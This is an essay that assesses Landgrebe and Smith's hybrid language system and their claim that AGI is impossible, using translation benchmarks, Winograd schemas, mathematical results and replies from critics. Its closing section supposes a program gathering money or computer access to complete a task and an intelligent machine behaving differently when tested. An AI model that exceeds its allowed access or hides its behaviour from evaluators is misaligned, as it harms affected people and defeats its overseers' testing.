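These are impressive figures for a system in daily use, but they come from the people who built it. The error rate is also hard to interpret, because the program passes on every bill it cannot process, and Landgrebe and Smith do not say how many it passes on. If it passed on the hardest fifth, the 0.3% would apply only to the easier bills. They also don't say whether the human figure covers the same bills as the program's.

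Landgrebe and Smith did not run a neural network on the same bills either. They argue that such a network would need billions of bills, while the German market produces two or three million a year.

### Seven requirements

Landgrebe and Smith list seven things that any real-world language system must do, and say that machine learning without prior knowledge cannot do them.

| Requirement | What the system must do | Their example |
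|---|---|---|
| Exactness | Be exact where necessary, not just approximate | Checking and paying an insurance claim |
| Information security | Avoid drastic errors after slight changes to the input | Coping with manipulated traffic signs |
| Robustness | Cope with radical changes, or report that it can't | Marking text it does not understand for a person to inspect |
| Data parsimony | Learn from thousands or millions of examples, not billions | Answering letters after a few thousand examples of each type |
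| Semantic fidelity | Interpret the input in its context | Not classing the Declaration of Independence as hate speech |
| Inference | Work out consequences and tell causes from correlations | Finding the required actions in a hospital discharge summary |
| Use of prior knowledge | Interpret situations with what it already knows | Knowing that a declaration of inability to pay implies an earlier request for payment |

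Landgrebe and Smith say that the claims system meets all seven requirements, but they give a measurement only for exactness. For security, they argue that the logical step catches any mistake the networks make in the step before. It would catch some mistakes, since an ontology in which officers give orders only to persons would rule out an order given to flour. But if a network wrongly linked "it" to the cat in "The cat caught the mouse because it was slow", the logical step would miss the error, because some cats are slow and the resulting formula would contradict nothing.

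### Translation

Translation was the paper's main example, and there the statistical approach has done far better than Landgrebe and Smith expected. Some rough arithmetic shows how unrealistic their yardstick for a bilingual speaker, a BLEU score of 75 to 85, was. Suppose a translation has the right length and each of its words matches the reference with the same probability $q$, independently of the rest. A sequence of $n$ words then matches with probability $q^n$, and the score is

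$$(q \cdot q^2 \cdot q^3 \cdot q^4)^{1/4} = q^{2.5}$$

A score of 75 requires $q \approx 0.89$, so two translators would have to choose the same word about nine times in ten. By the same arithmetic, the human translator whom Papineni and colleagues scored at 0.257 chose a matching word about 58% of the time.

BLEU did not even reliably identify the better system. WMT, the annual machine translation conference, runs a competition in which people also judge the output. *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (2019) notes that the systems people ranked first in 2018 and 2019 came sixth and eighth by BLEU.

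Human evaluations can also mislead. In 2018 a team announced that its Chinese-to-English system had reached parity with professional translators. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) attributed such findings to weak test design. Professional translators significantly preferred the human versions, while untrained raters did not, and the human advantage disappeared when the source texts were translations. The result also depends on which human translator the system is compared with. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) points out that, for German to English at WMT 2019, a system could reach parity with one professional translator but not with another.

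The 2025 competition avoided most of these faults. Professional translators judged the output, the texts were whole documents written in the source language, and the organisers picked difficult ones where they had enough material. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs, and level with or above the human translation in 10 of those. The human translations reached the top group in 6 of the 15 pairs that had them. Gemini scored 83.4 out of 100 from English to Russian, against 70.5 for the human translation, but 77.6 against 87.5 from English to Icelandic.

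Some of this reflects the quality of the human translations, which were not checked as a sworn or published translation would be. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) found that between 19% and 87% of the human reference passages in the WMT data for 2022 to 2024 contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. They also found that the human version ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024.

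The 2026 results are more favorable to human translators. According to the recalculation in *In the Blind* (2026), human translation from scratch scored highest among 44 systems. Translations that people made by editing a draft came eighth when scores were averaged over passages and second when they were averaged over documents. The ranking is approximate because human translations exist for only six of the sixteen language pairs and not every system was scored on the same texts. Across the three years, the best language models seem to translate many kinds of text about as well as an ordinary professional, but do worse for some languages and for speech.

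These models translate well without a hand-written ontology of the world, so the claim that a purely statistical translator must remain shallow has turned out wrong, at least if judged by the quality of its translations.

### Pronouns, small data and causes

The sentences about the cat and the mouse form a Winograd schema, a type of test that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. The two sentences in a schema differ by a word, which changes what the pronoun refers to. Landgrebe and Smith, whose paper went online in 2019, chose this kind of problem to show what networks cannot do, and claimed that the networks would fail. Kocijan and colleagues (2023), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, recount that by 2019 several systems had passed 90% accuracy on these problems. They were Transformer language models with some further training on similar sentences. The high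 scores count against Landgrebe and Smith's claim, even though they don't prove that the models reason about predators and speed, since the models may exploit associations between words.

Landgrebe and Smith were half right about data. Brown and colleagues showed in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that the language model GPT-3 could do many new tasks given a handful of examples in its prompt, with no further training. GPT-3 had first learned from hundreds of billions of words, so it did need as much data as they said. But this was general text, which a developer has to collect only once, so an insurer does not need a billion repair bills.

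Causation is harder to judge. The hybrid gets its causal knowledge from people, who write it into the ontologies, and a language model can get such knowledge from text. Neither method distinguishes cause from correlation in new data, which the smoking example seemed to require. Matching the lines of a repair bill does not require this ability, so the claims system is no evidence that the hybrid has it.

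### Failures without warning

Landgrebe and Smith look much better on exactness and robustness. In November 2026, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* reported on a test of seven chatbots in which 14% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Election offices have exact answers to these questions on file. The outdated answers are an example of the 2019 complaint that a stochastic model goes wrong without notice when the world changes. No insurer would accept a 14% error rate, although a rate on open questions isn't comparable with the 0.3% on one kind of bill.

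Kocmi and colleagues report that even leading translation systems still struggle with non-standard input, specialist terms and, in some language pairs, gender agreement. The gender problem resembles the one Hofstadter found with "his car and her car".

*In the Blind* reports a more striking case, in which several models were asked to translate a piece of old film dialogue from English into Kazakh. One model returned fluent Russian, although the instruction named Kazakh twice. Three neural networks that grade translations then rated the Russian text above every Kazakh candidate. Neither the translation model nor the graders flagged a problem. Other graders of this kind handle names poorly. When Kim and colleagues replaced a name in the reference translation with a wrong one, such as Pablo Picasso for a lesser-known painter, the two most robust metrics still gave a higher score with the wrong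 name in about a quarter of cases.

The researchers with the Kazakh problem solved it by adding a separate program to identify each text's language and deducting points from texts in the wrong one. Without the deduction, their method chose 162 texts in the wrong language out of 3,277. With a large enough deduction, it chose none. This supports the idea behind the hybrid, that a statistical model needs an outside check. But this check used no ontology or theorem prover, and it returned a probability itself.

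### What became of ontologies

Ontologies have prospered since 2019, but mostly in work other than language understanding. Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), the top-level ontology that Smith helped to develop, supplies general categories such as object, process and property, which specialists use to build ontologies of their own fields. It became an international standard in November 2021 (ISO/IEC 2021). In early 2024 the US Defense Department and the intelligence agencies adopted it, along with an extension called the Common Core Ontology, as a baseline standard for their ontologies (Gambini 2024). Landgrebe and Smith counted some 300 projects that used BFO. Wikipedia's article *Basic Formal Ontology* now gives more than 650.

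These users mainly want BFO for combining data. If one agency's database treats a repair as an event and another treats it as a property of the vehicle, a program that merges them will produce nonsense, and shared categories prevent this. That is a success, but it has little bearing on whether a computer needs an ontology to understand a sentence.

Systems that combine language models with explicit knowledge come closer to the 2019 proposal. In a 2026 competition on scientific texts in English and Turkish, teams corrected translations using a glossary. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* reports that a small, specially trained model outperformed GPT-5.2, a general model, but that models were still much worse than human experts at following expert terminology. So knowledge that experts write down still helps, but language models do not yet apply it reliably. A theorem prover would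 apply a rule the same way every time, provided the text had been put into the right form.

Mathematics has the purest version of the hybrid. Language models now write proofs in a formal language, and a program called Lean checks every step. Unlike in the 2019 design, the network supplies most of the content and the logic only verifies it. The weak point is translation into the formal language, as it was with the sentence about John's father. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the English one.

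Neither example supports the part of the design in which people write all the domain knowledge by hand for each new type of text. Landgrebe and Smith hoped that software would take over some of that work. Hand-written rules make most sense where people decide what the rules are. For example, somebody at an insurance company has to decide what it will pay for a rear window, so a model could not discover this by reading more text.

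## The later claim that human-level AI is mathematically impossible

The *Synthese* paper criticised one way of building language software and recommended another. By December 2019 Landgrebe and Smith were making a much larger claim. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that no computer program can master human conversation in general. They regard this ability as necessary for artificial general intelligence (AGI), machine intelligence on a par with ours, and conclude that AGI is impossible.

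This conclusion also applies to their own hybrid. They wrote that it succeeded with repair bills because it handled a narrow range of texts and reacted to one input at a time. By their argument, it would fail in a dialogue no matter how many facts about the speakers its builders put into it.

Landgrebe and Smith gave three reasons. No known type of mathematical model fits dialogue, conversations vary too much for anyone to collect enough training data, and much of what people mean never appears in their words. The first reason covers only known models. Elsewhere in the paper they referred to "our current mathematics" and left open that somebody might yet propose a suitable model.

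Their example for the first reason is a conversation between Mary and Jack. In round 7, Mary says something that reminds Jack of round 3, and then of an experience she knows nothing about, so his answer surprises her. Landgrebe and Smith call such answers "erratic", like the decay of a radioactive nucleus. They say these answers break the Markov assumption, on which the next step depends only on the one just before it. But today's language models don't make that assumption. They base each new word on all the earlier text that fits into their input, so round 3 can still affect what a model says in round 7. The model has no access to Jack's memory, but neither does Mary, and she can carry on talking. The comparison with radioactivity doesn't support their argument either. Nobody can predict when a particular nucleus will decay, yet physicists know half-lives precisely, and the same paper lists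 radioactive decay among the things that differential equations describe well.

### The argument of the book

The book appeared in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, as Hastings (2024), in *In Our Own Image*, notes. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, extend the claim from conversation to intelligence as a whole, and from existing software to any that people might invent. They say that no one will ever engineer a machine with the general intelligence even of a crow. Slightly shortened, the argument runs:

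1. An AGI needs an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer one is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. So an AGI is impossible.

The model has to be "synoptic", meaning it covers the whole system, and "adequate", meaning its predictions are accurate enough for the task. Landgrebe and Smith think such models exist only for what they call logic systems, such as a nuclear reactor in normal operation. A logic system has none of seven properties, any one of which would make it a complex system.

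| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | The system's elements and their interactions change over time | An economy in which new trades appear and old ones vanish |
| Element-dependent interactions | How things interact depends on what kind of thing they are | Proteins with different jobs in a cell |
| Force overlay | Several basic physical forces act together | A thundercloud, where gravity pulls on the droplets while electric charge builds up |
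| Non-ergodicity | The average over many cases doesn't show what happens to one case over time | A repeated coin toss that adds 50% to a player's money or takes away 40%: the average over all players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses |
| Drivenness | A supply of energy keeps the system out of equilibrium | An animal that eats |
| Context-dependence | The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting | Food that becomes part of a body |
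| Chaos | Tiny differences at the start grow into large ones | A double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another |

According to Landgrebe and Smith, human intelligence has all seven properties of complex systems, and every machine is a logic system. The double pendulum is a problem for this division because it is chaotic, and so counts as complex, yet a workshop can make one from two rods and two hinges. Its equations of motion fit on a page. The builder can't predict where it will be in a minute, but doesn't need to in order to build it.

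So the third premise rests on a confusion between predicting a system and making something that behaves like it. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, part of a symposium on the book in the journal *Cosmos + Taxis*, Rapaport (2024) made a similar point about steam engines, which people build without a full mathematical analysis of what goes on inside.

In their reply to the symposium, Landgrebe and Smith (2024) argue that engineers can meet a set of requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts the product's behaviour. But they later say that testing a machine need not be mathematical, and that no mathematical model exists for how car and aeroplane tyres slow down through friction. They also quote Landgrebe's comparison of neural network design to alchemy, in which engineers try out data and architectures until something works. He was writing about AlphaFold,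 a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which he considers a great achievement. If engineers can make tyres and AlphaFold without such a model, the lack of a predictive model of the brain doesn't show that they can't make an AGI.

### Counting conversations

Conversation is still Landgrebe and Smith's favourite example. In the reply, they point out that after very few exchanges there are more possible dialogues than stars in our galaxy, and after a few more, than stars in the universe. They conclude that nobody could ever obtain the training data.

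The arithmetic is right. Suppose that each turn allows 1,000 plausible replies. Four turns then give $10^{12}$ dialogues, which already exceeds the few hundred billion stars in the galaxy, and eight turns give

$$1000^8 = 10^{24}$$

A program that read a billion dialogues a second would need about 32 million years to get through them.

But a model may not need to sample every possibility in order to generalise. There are about $8 \times 10^{19}$ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and a child who has practised a few hundred sums can add any of them, because one procedure covers every pair. Go has roughly $10^{170}$ legal positions, and the program AlphaGo beat the best players after training on a tiny fraction of them. Landgrebe and Smith attribute that success to the game's fixed rules and automatic scoring. If they are right, the number of possibilities is not what prevents a model from generalising.

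The $10^{24}$ dialogues also overlap heavily, since each differs from thousands of others by a single reply. Someone who can answer a question about trains after a remark on the weather can usually answer it after a remark on football. People also hear only a tiny fraction of these dialogues, since a person who heard a new exchange every second for eighty years would hear about 2.5 billion. Landgrebe and Smith would say that people manage because they have intentions and a lifetime of experience. In that case the machine's problem is that it lacks intentions and experience, and the number of dialogues adds nothing to the argument.

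A better version of the argument is that people keep saying new kinds of things, so "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material", in a sentence Rapaport quotes from the book. A model trained on last year's conversations may well do worse on next year's. How much worse depends on how far new conversations reuse old grammar, topics and habits, which researchers can measure.

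In 2019, Landgrebe and Smith said an AGI must be able to talk about an open-ended variety of topics without requiring special effort from the other person. They now acknowledge that some people greeted ChatGPT as an AGI because it could respond on "every subject under the sun". But they say chatbots react to input and can't take part in a conversation or meet anyone's psychologically demanding needs. They report no test of either claim.

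### Objections and the authors' reply

Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's own university, objects that the book shows only that nobody knows how to model complex systems, not that it can't be done. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean "impossible" in the same sense that it is impossible for an algorithm to solve the halting problem. The proof of that result supposes that some program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A programmer could then write a second program that uses the first to predict whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite, which is a contradiction.

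Rapaport notes that the book has no proof of this kind. Landgrebe and Smith survey the existing methods, find that each fails, and cite the pessimism of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith said that success would require a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

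Landgrebe and Smith answer that mathematics can capture only regularities, and that this limit comes from the "almost certainly biological" foundations of our mathematical skills. This contradicts the book, where they defined mathematical impossibility as holding for reasons of mathematics alone and expressly not because of shortcomings in human brains. A biological limit on human mathematicians is such a shortcoming, and it might not apply to a machine that discovers mathematics for itself.

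Rapaport also objects that an imperfect emulation may be enough. Human drivers make mistakes, and human intelligence covers a range, so a machine would only have to fall within that range. Landgrebe and Smith reply that their argument does not depend on perfection. They say that nobody can model even a foraging parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error, and so nobody has any idea how to emulate intelligence "at any level of exactness".

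Landgrebe and Smith are right that their definition of an adequate model doesn't demand perfection. But if a model only has to be accurate enough for the task, they need to show that every rough emulation would be too rough. Saying "we have no idea how" shows only present ignorance, which is what Rapaport said they had established.

In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Simon grants, for the sake of argument, that some complex systems cannot be modelled. He reconstructs one line of thought in what he says is his own wording: people cope with the complex systems around them, but a computer could do so only by modelling some of these systems adequately and synoptically, which is impossible, so our brains are not computers. Simon objects that "cope" is ambiguous. People don't cope if the word means doing as well as someone who had such models,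 and if it means anything less, a computer might cope without them too.

Landgrebe and Smith deny that the book contains this argument and agree that it is flawed, but they add that "both premises 1. and 3. are false". Simon's first premise is that some complex systems cannot be adequately and synoptically modelled by computation, which is very close to the fourth step of the book's own argument. If it is false, their case for impossibility fails. This is probably a slip, since they had just been discussing the second and third premises. But they can't dismiss coping so easily, because the book's definition of AGI also includes any AI that copes with the world's problems about as well as people do.

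Simon's distinction between copying one individual and producing something of the same type does more damage. Chaos does make individual systems hard to predict. If two chaotic systems start a small distance $\delta_0$ apart, the distance after time $t$ is at first roughly

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$ measures how fast they diverge. With $\lambda = 1$ per day, an error grows a thousandfold in about seven days, and measuring ten times more precisely buys only 2.3 days more. In the book, Landgrebe and Smith conclude that even an approximation of a complex system must fail, because its results "will deviate exponentially from reality".

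But a model can deviate from one real system and still behave like a system of that kind. A simulation that misses a hurricane's path by hundreds of miles can't help a town decide whether to evacuate, but the simulated storm may still form, turn and weaken as hurricanes do. Similarly, if someone copied a person exactly and put the two in slightly different rooms, they would soon say different things, but neither would be less intelligent. An AGI would have to be intelligent, but it would not have to do what any particular person would do.

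Landgrebe and Smith don't address this distinction in their reply. They respond instead to Simon's example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules and form intricate moving patterns. They say such programs mimic some of the output of complex systems without being complex themselves. That may be true, but a machine needs only the right output to cope as well as people do.

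### Problems that are new to the machine

Landgrebe and Smith adopt the philosopher Max Scheler's definition of intelligence, under which an animal behaves intelligently if it responds suddenly and appropriately to a situation that is new to it, without trial and error. They say ChatGPT fails this standard because it "can respond only to prompts pertaining to the contents of its training material". They don't expect later versions to be different.

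Open problems in mathematics are a good test of this claim, because nobody can have put the solution into the training data. In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that GPT-5 could help a researcher who was stuck but almost certainly could not write a whole research paper (quoted in Willison 2025). Aaronson told the model why its answer was wrong, and its answers improved over several rounds. His later post *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* lists new results that AI found.

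The result that excited Aaronson most concerns the permanent of a matrix, which looks almost the same as the determinant. For a matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. Computers can find the determinant of a large matrix quickly. The new result is that for a matrix with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows at least in proportion to $n^2 \log\log n$. That is slightly faster than the number of entries, $n^2$.

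Aaronson also lists a disproof of Connes' rigidity conjecture, which says that certain groups can be recovered from algebras built from them. He includes a construction of non-sofic groups, which finite permutations cannot approximate. Another result, on quantum games, settled a question that a colleague had worked on as a student.

The models had presumably read about these problems and the methods people had tried, so Landgrebe and Smith could say that the prompts still "pertain" to the training material. But if their statement means only that models draw on what they have read, it is also true of mathematicians who work on these problems. If it means that models can't solve problems whose solutions they haven't seen, it is false. Scheler's ban on trial and error doesn't help their argument, because it would disqualify most human proofs.

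Machines have an advantage with proofs because a program can check them. Landgrebe and Smith allowed in 2019 that machines excel where they can score their own attempts, as in Go. Most office work has no such check, so these results don't show that AGI as Landgrebe and Smith define it has arrived or is close.

The second edition, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), keeps the first edition's core argument and adds a chapter on the limits of physics. Landgrebe and Smith now apply the argument explicitly to large language models, and they discuss practical intelligence, or knowing how to do something rather than knowing that something is true, which they say AI researchers ignore. In their view, AI systems are pieces of mathematics, which "cannot think, feel, or will". Even if that is true, it does not limit what the systems can do. On their view, a piece of mathematics that cannot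 think has disproved Connes' rigidity conjecture, and another might one day do an analyst's job. A machine could therefore count as an AGI under the coping half of their own definition without being able to think.

### "Artificial Intelligence without Fear"

The book's subtitle is meant to reassure readers, and Landgrebe and Smith base that reassurance on the impossibility of AGI. The Singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, would require a machine that could build a more intelligent one and, at least at first, persuade people to help it. They argue that only an AGI could do this, so the Singularity will not happen. They add that a machine can never have a will of its own.

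Simon replies that even if there is a limit on how well computers can cope with the world, some can still do better than people at tasks that matter for gaining power. A program might be hopeless at minding children in a playground, one of Landgrebe and Smith's examples of what machines can't do, and still be better than anyone at trading or breaking into computers. Landgrebe and Smith agree that computers outperform people at many tasks, but answer that seeking power presupposes a will.

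Landgrebe and Smith may be right that AI doesn't seek anything in the ordinary sense, but the danger doesn't depend on whether it does. AlphaGo surrounds territory on the board without wanting it. If a program gathers money or access to computers because these help it complete a task, its lack of desires doesn't help the people who lose out. Landgrebe and Smith would probably classify such cases under "ethics of human uses of AI", their preferred name for AI ethics. Doing so settles who is to blame, but doesn't make the harm less likely.

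The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland accepts Landgrebe and Smith's case against AGI but rejects their book's title. In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (2024), he argues that what technology does to people matters as much as what it can do, and warns of a "degeneration effect". Landgrebe and Smith concede that drivers are losing the ability to read maps. They reply that their book is about whether anyone can create intelligence, and that most people merely swap one repetitive habit for another, "from the rosary to the iPhone". Their reply describes the book's subject fairly but defends its title poorly, since people could come to depend on machines that are not intelligent at all.

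An anonymous reader's essay, Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), goes further and turns the argument into one about safety. The reviewer argues that people often build things they don't understand, so complexity may not prevent anyone from building an intelligent machine, though it may rule out a formal guarantee that the machine is safe. The reviewer is half joking, but the point follows naturally from what Landgrebe and Smith say. If nobody can predict a complex system mathematically, and engineers can build one anyway, then nobody can prove in advance how it will behave. Engineers would have to rely on testing, as they do with aeroplane tyres, but an intelligent machine, unlike a tyre, might behave differently when it is being tested.
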